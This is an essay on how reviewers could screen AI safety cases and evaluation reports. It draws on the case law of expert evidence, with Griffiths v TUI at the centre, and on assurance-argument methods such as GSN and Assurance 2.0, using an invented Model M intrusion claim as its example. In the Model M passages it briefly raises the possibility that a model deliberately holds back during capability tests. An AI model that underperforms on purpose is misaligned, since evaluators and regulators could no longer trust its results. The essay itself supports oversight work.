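# Screening AI safety cases and evaluation reports before substantive review

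## Safety arguments and the two stages of review

A safety case is a document that uses evidence and a structured argument to justify the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the practice later spread to petrochemicals, transport, aerospace and defence. Developers of the most capable AI systems have recently begun to adopt it.

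The recipient of a safety case has to check first whether it gives reasons that a reader can assess, and then whether those reasons are good. These checks are separate because a document can report many test results without explaining what they show about safety, and even a clearly explained argument can be wrong.

### What the documents contain and who uses them

A safety case has three parts. The claim is the statement that the developer wants others to accept. The evidence is a set of observable facts, such as test results, mathematical models, expert surveys or records of how a company handles incidents. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to justify the claim. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) count four parts in *Safety cases for frontier AI* because they divide the claim into an objective and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough"; in their example, the yearly probability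 of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million. The scope specifies which system the claim covers, who can use it, and how long the claim holds.

They insist that a safety case must contain an argument, which distinguishes it from a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reproduces an older definition that calls for a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A reader can check whether a case is comprehensible before judging whether it is compelling or valid.

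In an evaluation report, a developer or tester publishes a model's test results and explains what they think the results show. Companies call these reports "model cards", "system cards" or "safety cards", among other names. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, group them all as "model reports" and note that developers cite them to support important claims about risk. It is less clear whether an evaluation report is also a safety case. Buhl and colleagues write that system cards "arguably already make inability arguments", meaning arguments that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. The qualifier "arguably" is needed because readers often have to supply the argument themselves. Evaluation reports and safety cases both at least contain material for an assurance argument, a wider term for any argument offered to justify confidence in a property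 of a system.

The developer normally writes the safety case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it. A board or regulator then uses it to decide whether to build, release or license the system. Buhl and colleagues report that in the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence.

Most readers of AI safety cases still work at the company developing the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation for any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) to continue. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*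 notes that the guidelines do not cover later decisions to use a model internally or release it. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Some outsiders now see part of this material. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that work by four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, will complement its safety cases.

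Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give a public authority, the AI Office, a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The report covers how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the gravest risks. But according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the developer itself first judges whether the risks are acceptable and then decides whether to go ahead.

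### One claim in three versions

Suppose a developer wants to release a system called Model M, and people worry that a criminal could tell it to break into a company's computers and then leave it to work alone. The developer claims that "Model M cannot carry out a network intrusion without human help." The developer, the model and the results are invented. Here are three ways to write this claim.

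> *Version A.* In the opinion of our head of security testing, Model M cannot carry out a network intrusion without human help.

> *Version B.* In the opinion of our head of security testing, Model M cannot carry out a network intrusion without human help. It solved 3 of 40 test tasks.

> *Version C* repeats the text of Version B, then adds: Before testing, we decided to treat the model as able to carry out an intrusion if it solved 8 or more tasks. Two outside specialists built the tasks from the steps that every intrusion in their own records had required: getting in, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and taking data out. An attacker needs all four, so a model that fails most of these tasks should fail at a whole intrusion. We trained the model on worked solutions to similar tasks, switched off its refusals, gave it standard attack tools and allowed ten attempts at each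 task, counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. We assume that nobody will train the released model further, that much better tools for directing it will not appear within six months, and that the model did not hold back during the tests. We would have withdrawn the conclusion if the model had solved 8 tasks or completed one intrusion on our practice network.

Version A is a bare assertion because its conclusion rests only on the authority of whoever states it. A sceptical reader can look into the expert's career but cannot examine the reasoning.

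Version B looks better but is hardly more useful. Even three successes out of forty might be alarming if the tasks were among the hardest that professionals face. If the model refused most of the tasks because of its safety training, the score is little evidence of what it could do if someone bypassed that training. McCaslin and colleagues describe this problem in real reports, where a reader may be unable to tell whether a poor score reflects a weak model, a weak attempt to elicit its abilities, or safeguards that the testers did not test hard enough.

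Most of what Version C adds follows a pattern for inability arguments from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). A red team, a group playing the attacker, lists the ways that users or the AI system itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer shows that the system fails even after training aimed at the tasks, that such training reliably brings out any ability the system has, and that the system will remain unable while it is in use. Finally, the developer must argue that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people and systems it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues expect this last step to be difficult because a red team will not think of everything.

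The threshold and the closing sentence of Version C correspond to two items in McCaslin and colleagues' proposed checklist. One is whether a report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The other is whether it gives conditions that would falsify its conclusions, and whether the developer registered them in advance.

Version C is still far from complete. It contains no argument that two specialists are as inventive as the criminals they stand in for, which is the step Clymer and colleagues single out. But a reader can see the gap and press the developer on it.

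### Screening and substantive assessment

Buhl and colleagues treat review as a single step between writing a safety case and deciding on it, but it helps to divide that step in two. In screening, the reviewer first checks whether anyone can assess the document at all, without judging whether its conclusion is right. Substantive assessment is the full review of whether the evidence and reasoning justify the conclusion. Separating the two is practical because a full review takes a lot of scarce expert time.

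A screener can admit the document to review, return it with questions, or refuse it. The screener should admit Version C. Version B should go back to its author with questions about what the tasks were, what score would have worried the author, and how hard the author tried. The author could answer these in an afternoon if the work exists. The screener can ask little about Version A except "why?", and should refuse it if the reply is another assertion. A substantive reviewer instead decides whether to accept the conclusion, accept it for a narrower use or a shorter period, or reject it.

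Both stages look at the same passages but put different questions to them, as they would for Version C:

| Part of the document | Screening | Substantive assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Does the developer state one, and when it was fixed? | Is 8 the right line, and is 3 clearly below it? |
| Choice of tasks | Does the developer link the tasks to a real intrusion? | Do the tasks cover the ways in which attackers work? |
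| Effort to draw out the ability | Does the developer describe the methods in enough detail to criticise? | Could a determined attacker get more out of the model? |
| Assumptions | Does the developer list them? | Are they likely to hold for six months? |
| Result that would change the conclusion | Does the developer name one? | Would these tests have produced it if the model were dangerous? |

The threshold in Version C is 8 tasks out of 40, or one in five. If the tasks are independent and equally hard, a model with a true success rate of one in five would score 3 or lower about 3 times in 100. The substantive reviewer, rather than the screener, judges whether that margin is wide enough for a decision about computer crime. The reviewer can do this calculation for Version C because it states a threshold, but not for Version B, which reports the same score without one.

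A screen should not include the checks that Buhl and colleagues describe as part of a fuller review. In that review, reviewers check whether the smaller claims together imply the main one and whether the evidence supports each of them. They also verify selected items themselves, for instance by rerunning some of the tests.

Passing a screen therefore does not show that a system is safe, because clearly stated reasons can still be bad ones. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues warn that logical fallacies in a documented argument may undermine a system's safety claims. Version C would pass a screen, but its argument would fail if the model had held back during the tests, a possibility that Buhl and colleagues take seriously for future systems.

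Failing a screen does not show that a system is dangerous, either. Version A may be true, and the head of security testing may have done everything that Version C describes without writing it down. Developers may also have good reasons to leave things out. A detailed account of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers withhold such details from the public, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Commercial secrecy can also keep evidence out of a report. Under Apollo Research's published terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask for the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, although Apollo can explain how the cuts affect a reader's ability to assess those conclusions. A public version might therefore fail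 a screen that the full version would pass.

Buhl and colleagues accept that, in theory, there may be good reasons to think a system is safe that are hard to write down, though they find it hard to imagine such a case in practice. They also assume a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Under that assumption, a refused document can delay a release because the attempt to show that the system is safe has failed, even if nobody has found a fault in the system.

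### Which parts of a screening standard exist

As of early December 2026, no regulator, standards body or developer appears to have adopted a screening rule for AI safety cases, though some parts of one already exist. Such a rule would set "minimum standards", a term from the law of expert evidence. It would need to specify what a document must contain, who checks it and what happens if it falls short.

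The safety case and its parts are well established in engineering, where they originated. Guidelines for reviewers are also common in industries that use safety cases, according to Buhl and colleagues. For AI, Clymer and colleagues recommended in 2024 that institutions draw up "soft guidelines" for assessing safety cases. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was still working on a framework for its own safety cases.

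The EU's Code requires developers who sign it to hand over a document, but signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance with the AI Act by other appropriate means. The form of outside inspection is even less settled. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, in which outside assessors work within a company.

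Standards for content are still proposals. *EvalCards* (2025) surveys common failings in evaluation reporting and suggests a format. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes the question "Are all reporting fields populated, or if not, explained?", which is close to a completeness screen. Completeness alone is a weak test, because a developer could fill every field with sentences like Version A.

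STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues drew up after consulting 23 experts, comes nearest to what a screener needs. One of its stated aims is to help outsiders tell whether a report gives enough detail for them to assess the rigour of the tests. It explicitly addresses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation itself. Its first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, so it would not formally apply to Model M, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend to cybersecurity. Outsiders can use STREAM to score a report, but a low score does not oblige anyone to send the report back.

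Legislators and companies are meanwhile arguing about the broader duties that a screen would depend on. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the absence of safety evidence before release. In the United States, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability, but their proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας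 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

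## Bare assertion and weak reasoning in the law of expert evidence

Judges often have to settle disputes about subjects they know little about, such as explosives or infectious disease. They rely on expert witnesses, so they have had to decide what to do when an expert gives an opinion with few or no reasons. The phrase "minimum standards" comes from an English case on that problem, *Griffiths v TUI*, in which a man who fell ill on holiday sued his travel company. Four courts considered the same short expert report between 2019 and 2023, and each appeal court reversed the court below it.

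### Why judges want reasons from experts

The classic statement on bare expert opinion is Lord President Cooper's in *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh*, a Scottish case of 1953. A property owner claimed that blasting for a new sewer had damaged nearby houses. The other side's explosives experts testified that it could not have done so. The owner called an architect, an engineer and a builder, but no explosives specialist, and still won. Lord Cooper wrote that the parties had sought a court's decision, not "an oracular pronouncement by an expert". In the UK Supreme Court's *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023), Lord Hodge explained that Lord Cooper objected to a bare opinion because nobody can test it by cross-examination or appraise it independently.

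The UK Supreme Court returned to this point in *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016). A home carer slipped while visiting a client after weeks of snow and ice, and she relied on a health and safety expert in her claim against her employer. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2016), the court set out four considerations for admitting expert evidence: whether the evidence will assist the court, whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and experience, whether the witness is impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge underpins the evidence.

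Lord Reed and Lord Hodge added that experts must explain the basis of their opinions. Lord Cooper had written that a bare *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it") carries little weight. They thought this too generous and called such evidence "worthless". But they also quoted a South African judge, Wessels, who had said there might be an exception where nobody disputes the opinion. One of the questions in *Griffiths* was later whether that exception exists.

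### One short report in four courts

Peter Griffiths and his family went on an all-inclusive holiday to Turkey in August 2014. He ate a burger at Birmingham airport before the flight. After that he ate only at the hotel, apart from one meal at a restaurant in the local town on 7 August. He fell ill on 4 August, began to recover, then fell ill again on 10 August. Three days later he went into hospital, where a stool sample showed several parasites and viruses. If he had won, the trial judge would have awarded him £29,000 for his suffering and lasting symptoms, plus some other costs.

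Hugh Pennington, a professor of microbiology, reported on the cause of Mr Griffiths's illness. The substance of his report ran to four paragraphs, according to Barber, a barrister who summarised the Court of Appeal's decision. Professor Pennington did not think Mr Griffiths had amoebic dysentery, because the cysts in the sample look like those of a harmless and much more common species, and because the disease usually comes on gradually, with bloody diarrhoea. He thought a virus less likely than a bacterium because Mr Griffiths had not vomited. Of the organisms in the sample, he considered the parasite giardia by far the most likely cause. Giardia takes between 1 and 14 days to cause symptoms, and Mr Griffiths had been at the hotel for two days when he first fell ill and nine when the illness returned. After giving similar figures for two kinds of bacteria, the professor concluded that contaminated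 food or drink from the hotel had probably caused the illness.

Professor Pennington did not explain that last step. An incubation period of 1 to 14 days also fits the burger at the airport. If the second illness was a new infection, that period fits the restaurant meal as well. He accepted that there might have been two infections, but he did not discuss the restaurant.

TUI had permission to use its own microbiologist and obtained a report from one, but chose not to rely on it. It sent Professor Pennington ten written questions under Part 35 of the English Civil Procedure Rules. One question was about the range of expert opinion on the cause and where he stood within it. He replied that suitable experts would consider the symptoms, the microbes common in Turkey, their incubation periods and the length of the stay, and that he "did the same". In another answer he wrote that the importance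 of any meal outside the hotel would depend on what the patient had eaten, when and how often. TUI did not ask him to attend the trial for cross-examination. It first set out its criticisms of his report in a document it served the afternoon before the trial.

In the County Court, Judge Truman accepted the evidence of Mr and Mrs Griffiths in full but dismissed the claim, for reasons reproduced in the High Court's *Griffiths v TUI UK Ltd* (2020). She found "a huge gap in reasoning" between facts such as the incubation periods and the conclusion that the hotel was at fault. The professor had not explained why he discounted the airport and restaurant meals, or why he favoured a bacterial cause over a viral one when the laboratory had found viruses and parasites but no bacteria. He had also not dealt with sources of infection other than food, such as the air conditioning or a leaking nappy in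 the swimming pool. She wrote that the court "is not a rubber stamp". She accepted that he might have good reasons for his view, drawn from long experience, but he had not given them to her.

Mr Griffiths appealed to the High Court, where Mr Justice Martin Spencer set a different limit on when a court may reject undisputed expert evidence. He imagined a one-sentence report giving Professor Pennington's opinion that food or drink from the hotel had probably caused the illness. He held that a court could always reject such a report, even if nobody disputed it. Version A, the bare opinion of the head of security testing at the invented developer of Model M, has the same form.

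The judge then considered reports that contain more than this. TUI had argued that an undisputed report should normally prevail only if it is complete, has enough reasoning for a reader to understand its conclusions, and does not conflict with the facts. He thought this test would make it too easy to reject evidence that nobody had contradicted. Where the other side has neither brought conflicting evidence nor cross-examined the expert, he held, a court may not weigh the expert's reasoning at all. It need only check that the report meets "certain minimum standards", which he took from Practice Direction 35, the court's instructions on what an expert report must contain. Experts must, among other things:

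- give their qualifications and the material they relied on;
- set out the facts and instructions behind their opinions;
- name whoever carried out any test, and give that person's qualifications;
- summarise the range of opinion, where there is one, and give reasons for their own;
- summarise their conclusions and state any qualification to them;
- confirm that they understand their duty to the court.

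The judge found that only the item on the range of opinion in this list obliges experts to explain their conclusions. He held that if nobody had challenged a report, the court had to assume that some reasoning lay behind it. Professor Pennington's report had "serious deficiencies" but met the standard, and Mr Griffiths won.

The Court of Appeal restored the trial judge's decision by two to one in October 2021. All three judges rejected the High Court's rule. In *Griffiths v TUI UK Ltd 2021 EWCA Civ 1442*, the barrister Pennock reads all three as agreeing that a court may always check whether an expert has given reasons. They disagreed about whether TUI could fairly save its criticisms of the expert's report for the closing speech. Lord Justice Bean called this "litigation by ambush". Lady Justice Asplin and Lord Justice Nugee saw nothing unfair in it as long as TUI did not accuse the expert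 of dishonesty, although Barber notes that Lady Justice Asplin considered it a "high-risk" tactic.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously sided with him in November 2023. Lord Hodge agreed that the quality of an expert's reasoning matters greatly, but he decided the appeal on the fairness of the trial. Under a long-standing rule, a party must normally challenge a witness in cross-examination on any important point of evidence it wants the court to reject. This gives the witness a chance to explain and helps the judge assess the evidence. TUI had not followed the rule, and its written questions had not warned Professor Pennington of the criticisms to come.

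Lord Hodge called the report "terse" and wrote that it should have contained more reasoning, but he did not accept that it was a bare assertion. He identified four steps in it: the tests had found giardia, giardia is common in Turkey, the timing was consistent with an infection at the hotel, and the main alternative diagnoses were unlikely. These steps support giardia as the cause and make the hotel a possible source, but they do not show that the hotel was a more likely source than the restaurant. Lord Hodge found that comparison in the written answers, which he took to mean that Professor Pennington had compared the many meals at the hotel with one at the airport and one in town. He thought that, in a claim of fairly low value, the professor might have considered his full reasoning to be implicit.

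### What the Supreme Court kept

Lord Hodge described seven situations in which a party may be able to attack evidence without first challenging the witness in cross-examination. Doughty Street Chambers' *TUI and the 7 exceptions* notes that the list is not exhaustive.

1. The challenge concerns a side issue, and fairness does not require a reply.
2. The evidence of fact is so incredible that no explanation could rescue it.
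3. The expert asserts an opinion and gives no reasoning for it.
4. The report contains an obvious mistake, such as a contradiction between two of its parts.
5. The witnesses' evidence contradicts the facts that the expert assumed.
6. The expert has already had a fair chance to answer the criticism or clarify the report, for example in reply to focused written questions.
7. The report does not comply with Practice Direction 35. Much depends on how serious the failure is, and a party would be wise to ask for the judge's directions first.

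The list does not include reasoning that looks inadequate. Lord Hodge wrote that reasoning differs from a bare assertion even when it can be criticised as inadequate. The High Court's distinction between the two survived, as did the power to reject a bare assertion that nobody has disputed. He doubted that a bare assertion could help a court at all, unless the other side had in effect admitted that it was correct.

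In *Griffiths v TUI (UK) Ltd* (2023), the UK Supreme Court accepted only part of the idea of minimum standards. A serious breach of Practice Direction 35 may expose a report to attack, but the court did not make compliance the whole test. Lord Hodge also disagreed with the High Court's view that experts need not give their reasons. The Practice Direction requires experts to confirm that they know the official guidance on expert evidence, and that guidance puts the summary of conclusions "after the reasoning". The headnote to the official law report therefore lists stated reasoning among the Practice Direction's requirements.

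The flexible rule about fair challenge replaced the High Court's ban on weighing undisputed reports, although the practical result can be much the same. Doughty Street Chambers concludes that a court must now accept unchallenged expert evidence unless one of the exceptions applies.

TUI complained that this would force defendants to pay for cross-examination in small claims whenever the claimant's expert had written a poor report. Lord Hodge answered that defendants could send the expert more focused written questions that set out each challenge clearly and left room for an explanation. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the court may decide that the expert has had enough chance to explain, and the defendant can then criticise the report without calling the expert to court.

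TUI had asked Professor Pennington how his opinion would change if the court found that Mr Griffiths had eaten outside the hotel. The question invited a general answer, which he gave. TUI could have asked a more specific question by reminding him that Mr Griffiths ate at a restaurant on 7 August and fell ill again three days later, then asking why the hotel was still the more likely source of the second illness. He would then have had to supply the missing step in his reasoning or admit that he could not.

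### Three legal thresholds

English courts expect an expert to give some reasoning, and a party that finds the reasoning weak must normally challenge it. Australian and American courts set higher thresholds and apply them when deciding whether to admit the evidence, before anyone weighs it.

In the Australian case *Makita v Sprowles* (2001), a woman who had slipped on a staircase at work relied on an expert who considered the stairs slippery. Justice Heydon, in the New South Wales Court of Appeal, set out what a party must show before a court can admit an expert's opinion. The expert must identify the facts they observed or assumed, and the party must prove the assumed facts by other evidence. The expert must also explain how specialised knowledge, applied to those facts, leads to the opinion, so a judge can test the reasoning instead of trusting the witness.

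The High Court of Australia took up this requirement in *Dasreef v Hawchar* (2011). Mr Hawchar had worked with stone for Dasreef and developed silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. An expert gave evidence that the dust had far exceeded the permitted level. Most of the judges held that this evidence was inadmissible as an estimate of Mr Hawchar's exposure, because nobody had shown that the expert's training or experience equipped him to make one. They treated this as a question of admissibility, not weight, so a persuasive manner or a distinguished career could not make up for the missing proof. The same judges noted that the requirement can sometimes be met with very little explanation, as when a medical specialist gives a diagnosis in his or her own field.

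American federal judges also have to decide whether an expert's reasoning is reliable. The US Supreme Court gave trial judges this task in *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They may consider whether a theory has been tested, whether it has been published after peer review, the method's error rate, and whether other scientists accept it. In *General Electric v Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on experiments in which infant mice had developed tumours after massive doses. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. It held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by "the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's unsupported word, and may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

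Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the American test for expert testimony. Since December 2023, it has expressly required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The testimony must help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The committee behind the 2023 amendment explained that many judges had wrongly left juries to weigh whether the expert had a sufficient factual basis and had applied the method reliably. In 2025 the committee proposed Rule 707, which would extend these conditions to machine-generated evidence that no human expert presents.

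Suppose that someone sues the developer of Model M, and the developer offers each version of its claim about network intrusion as an expert's report. The likely results are:

| | England: some reasoning | Australia: reasoning that a court can test | United States: reliable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: opinion alone | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Version B: opinion and a score | Uncertain | Probably fails | Probably fails |
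| Version C: opinion, score and argument | Passes | Probably passes, if the developer proves the facts it relies on | Uncertain |

Version A is equivalent to the High Court's one-sentence report. In the United States, experience alone can sometimes support an opinion, but under the committee's 2000 note to Rule 702, witnesses who rely on it must explain how it leads to their conclusion, which the head of security testing does not do. The Australian allowance for medical diagnosis is unlikely to help either, because predicting what an AI system cannot do is hardly a settled specialism like medical diagnosis.

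Version B adds that the model solved 3 of 40 test tasks. A generous English judge might fill in the obvious step, as Lord Hodge did for Professor Pennington, and infer from the model's failure on most of the tasks that it lacks the ability. A stricter judge would reply that Professor Pennington at least wrote down several steps, whereas Version B gives a score with no reasoning. Version B also doesn't identify who ran the tests, which breaches Practice Direction 35. In Australia the developer would have to explain how, based on expert knowledge, a score of 3 out of 40 supports the conclusion "cannot", and Version B doesn't explain this. An American judge would probably find an analytical gap between the score and the conclusion.

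Version C sets out its method, its assumptions and the link between the tasks and a real intrusion, which is far more than English law requires. The developer would find the Australian rule about assumed facts harder to satisfy, because it would need evidence that the specialists' records match what Version C reports and that the model did not hold back during the tests. In the United States, the judge would also have to decide whether failure at the test tasks reliably predicts failure at a real intrusion. Joiner's experts faced a similar difficulty in arguing from mice to humans. The developer might persuade the judge, but only after an argument about the merits of its method.

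The table leaves out some overlap between these systems. *Kennedy v Cordia* also requires a reliable body of knowledge, so an opponent in Britain could argue that AI testing is too young a field to provide one.

### Applying the rules to safety review

These rules bind courts, not people who review safety cases or evaluation reports. The English rule is the hardest to adapt to such reviews because it depends heavily on how a trial works.

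In an English civil trial, the two sides define the dispute, and the judge normally settles only the issues they raise. If one side leaves an expert unchallenged, the judge can fairly treat this as that side's choice. In a safety review, there may be nobody opposing the developer, and the people the system might harm are usually absent. A reviewer who copied the rule in *Griffiths* would have to accept weak arguments because nobody had disputed them. The duty to accept unchallenged evidence therefore does not carry over to safety reviews, and Lord Hodge explained its purpose by reference to "an adversarial system of justice".

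The distinction between missing and inadequate reasoning carries over to safety reviews because it does not depend on having an opponent. Lord Cooper's point that nobody can appraise a bare opinion applies to a safety engineer as much as to a judge. But while a little reasoning in an unchallenged report may be enough to win a court case, as it was for Mr Griffiths, in a safety review it should only be enough to move the document from screening to substantive assessment.

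Lord Hodge's advice about focused questions suits a reviewer even better than a litigant. Judge Truman had to decide the case on the answers to TUI's questions, but a reviewer in contact with the developer can write again. Each question should name the doubt behind it. If the reviewer asked the developer of Model M for "more detail on testing", the developer would probably send more pages. It would be more useful to ask how many of the 37 failed tasks the model had refused to attempt.

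With this freedom, a reviewer has little reason to fill gaps by guessing. Lord Hodge pieced together Professor Pennington's reasoning from scattered remarks because the trial was over and TUI had never given the professor a proper chance to explain himself. A reviewer who did the same for Version B would be supplying an argument on the developer's behalf, possibly a stronger one than the developer had.

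The High Court assumed that some reasoning must lie behind an expert's conclusion. Lord Hodge did not rely on that assumption, even though the expert, Professor Pennington, had signed a statement of truth and owed a duty to the court. The assumption is even less suitable for safety review, because someone who writes a safety case may have made no such commitment.

The burden of proof needs more careful treatment, because Mr Griffiths also carried it. TUI's barrister, Howard Stevens, argued that TUI had not asked the trial judge to find the professor wrong, only to find the claim unproven. According to the summary of his argument in the law report of the UK Supreme Court's decision, he added that a duty to cross-examine would give claimants another chance to improve inadequate evidence. Lord Hodge dismissed the distinction between "wrong" and "unproven" as hair-splitting, because the trial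 judge had rejected the professor's conclusion either way.

The distinction is useful in a safety review. Where the applicant carries the burden of proof, as Buhl and colleagues assume, "unproven" is an ordinary reason to withhold approval. The extra opportunity that Stevens objected to is also an advantage, because a developer that goes back to repair a weak argument may discover that the weakness is in the system itself. Rule 702 is a better model than the English rule because it requires the party offering evidence to show that the evidence is good enough.

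The rest of the American test is harder to use for screening. It requires a judge to decide whether the expert's method is reliable, partly to protect a jury from evidence it might trust too readily. A safety reviewer has no jury to protect and will examine the method during substantive assessment. The Australian requirement to expose the reasoning is easier for a screener to check by reading, although proof of the assumed facts would have to wait for the full review.

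Lord Hodge tolerated a terse report partly because he thought that such brief reasoning "may have been proportionate" in a dispute of that value. Proportionality is a sensible principle for safety review too, but a system that could help criminals break into companies' computers needs a fuller explanation than a claim about a stomach illness.

Asking for fuller explanations can make reports too long. Mr Griffiths's barrister, Robert Weir, argued that every expert leaves some steps implicit, and that courts would encourage long-windedness if they rejected reports for failing to answer every possible challenge. Lord Hodge made a similar point about experts who write at length to defend themselves. Developers could react in the same way, and a reviewer might have to read hundreds of pages to discover that none connects the test score to the conclusion.

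## What counts as stated reasoning in a safety argument

The sentence that connects a test score to a conclusion is called a warrant. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced the term in the 1950s, when he divided everyday arguments into a claim, the data offered for it, and the warrant that explains why the data support the claim. Safety engineers later based their methods for writing safety cases on his model. Those methods let us say fairly exactly what a document must contain before anyone can follow its reasoning.

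### Claims, data and warrants

A two-line example in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the British engineering organisation the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), shows how data, claim and warrant fit together. A vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, so the driver is breaking the speed limit. The speed is the data and the offence is the claim. The example leaves out the warrant, which is that the limit on this road is below 80 mph. Once someone writes the warrant down, a reader knows what to check next. If the vehicle is on a private road, the conclusion fails even though the speed is correct.

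Engineers usually draw safety arguments as diagrams, and two notations are common. The consultancy Adelard developed one of them, Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), whose elements are the three parts of a safety case. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, the argument element describes how the author means to support the claim, and it is optional when the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well.

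Adelard's examples of the argument element vary in how much they explain. "Because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards" gives a reason, while "argue by considering safety of subsystems" only states a plan. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument element more strictly, as a warrant, meaning a rule that connects what the safety case's author knows or assumes to the claim.

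The other notation is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which researchers at the University of York created in the early 1990s under Toulmin's influence. It shows claims as rectangles called goals and references to evidence as circles called solutions. A parallelogram, called a strategy, describes how lower goals support a higher one. Other shapes hold context, justifications and assumptions. An assumption in GSN is a statement the author has deliberately left unsupported.

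In a small example of a GSN diagram from Yuan and Kelly, the top goal is that a certain hazard cannot occur. The strategy, "Argument from diverse forms of evidence", leads to two lower goals: a formal analysis shows that the hazardous condition cannot arise, and extensive testing has not produced it. The strategy names a type of argument but does not explain why tests that never produced the hazard support the claim that it cannot occur. A screener therefore has to read the strategy's text, because a completed strategy may still contain no warrant.

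### Side-claims and defeaters

To close such gaps, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter form of CAE in which each step should be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. Most safety arguments are inductive, in that the support makes the claim likely but does not guarantee it. To make a step deductive, the author adds a side-claim that states what else has to hold. For example, an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list needs the side-claim that the list is complete. A side-claim works much like a warrant, but the author must also support it with evidence.

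The SCSC standard is more permissive about induction. It notes that a critic can always, in theory, find a fact that would invalidate an inductive step, and warns reviewers against pursuing an unattainable deductive argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, reply that every inductive step contains an unidentified doubt, which the author should remove or at least identify. A screener doesn't need to settle this dispute. Judging whether a step is truly deductive requires knowledge of the subject, but a screener can check whether the author has given a warrant at all.

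Bloomfield and Rushby also divide the argument from a test to a conclusion into two steps. The author first makes a claim about "something measured", for instance that the tests exercised a program's decisions to a set standard, and then a claim about "something useful", such as that the program contains no unreachable code. A theory of the test method has to justify the second step by explaining what the method can show. Version B, the invented developer's bare score for Model M, goes from something measured to something useful without justifying that step.

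A warrant may be missing because nobody has worked out what the test shows. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that current AI evaluations rely on random testing, red teams and similar methods that give very low confidence, and that the field lacks theories linking the results to safety.

In Assurance 2.0, authors also record defeaters, which are doubts stated as specific challenges to specific points in the argument. Undercutting defeaters challenge the link between evidence and claim, as the private road does in the speeding example. Rebutting defeaters are evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of Model M breaking into a network by itself. Before the case is finished, the author must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk.

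### Kelly's steps for reviewing an argument

In 2007 Tim Kelly, a safety engineer who had written his doctoral thesis at York on managing safety cases, published a method for reviewing assurance arguments. The SCSC standard reproduces it. The reviewer works through four steps:

1. **Comprehension.** Identify the main claims, the evidence, the assumptions and the approach.
2. **Well-formedness.** Look for structural errors, including circular arguments, claims with nothing beneath them, and evidence with no clear role.
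3. **Expressive sufficiency.** Check whether the author has explained the inferences and the context well enough for a reader to understand the argument fully.
4. **Criticism and defeat.** Judge whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion.

Each step takes more expertise than the last. Kelly advises the reviewer to stop when a failure at one step would undermine the next, since there is little point in criticising an argument that nobody can follow. An engineering review that follows this method already includes a screen, although the standard does not use that term.

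Comprehension and well-formedness clearly belong in screening. Comprehension can still be slow because, according to SCSC, reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find out what the argument is. Checking the structure is easier, and software can do some of it.

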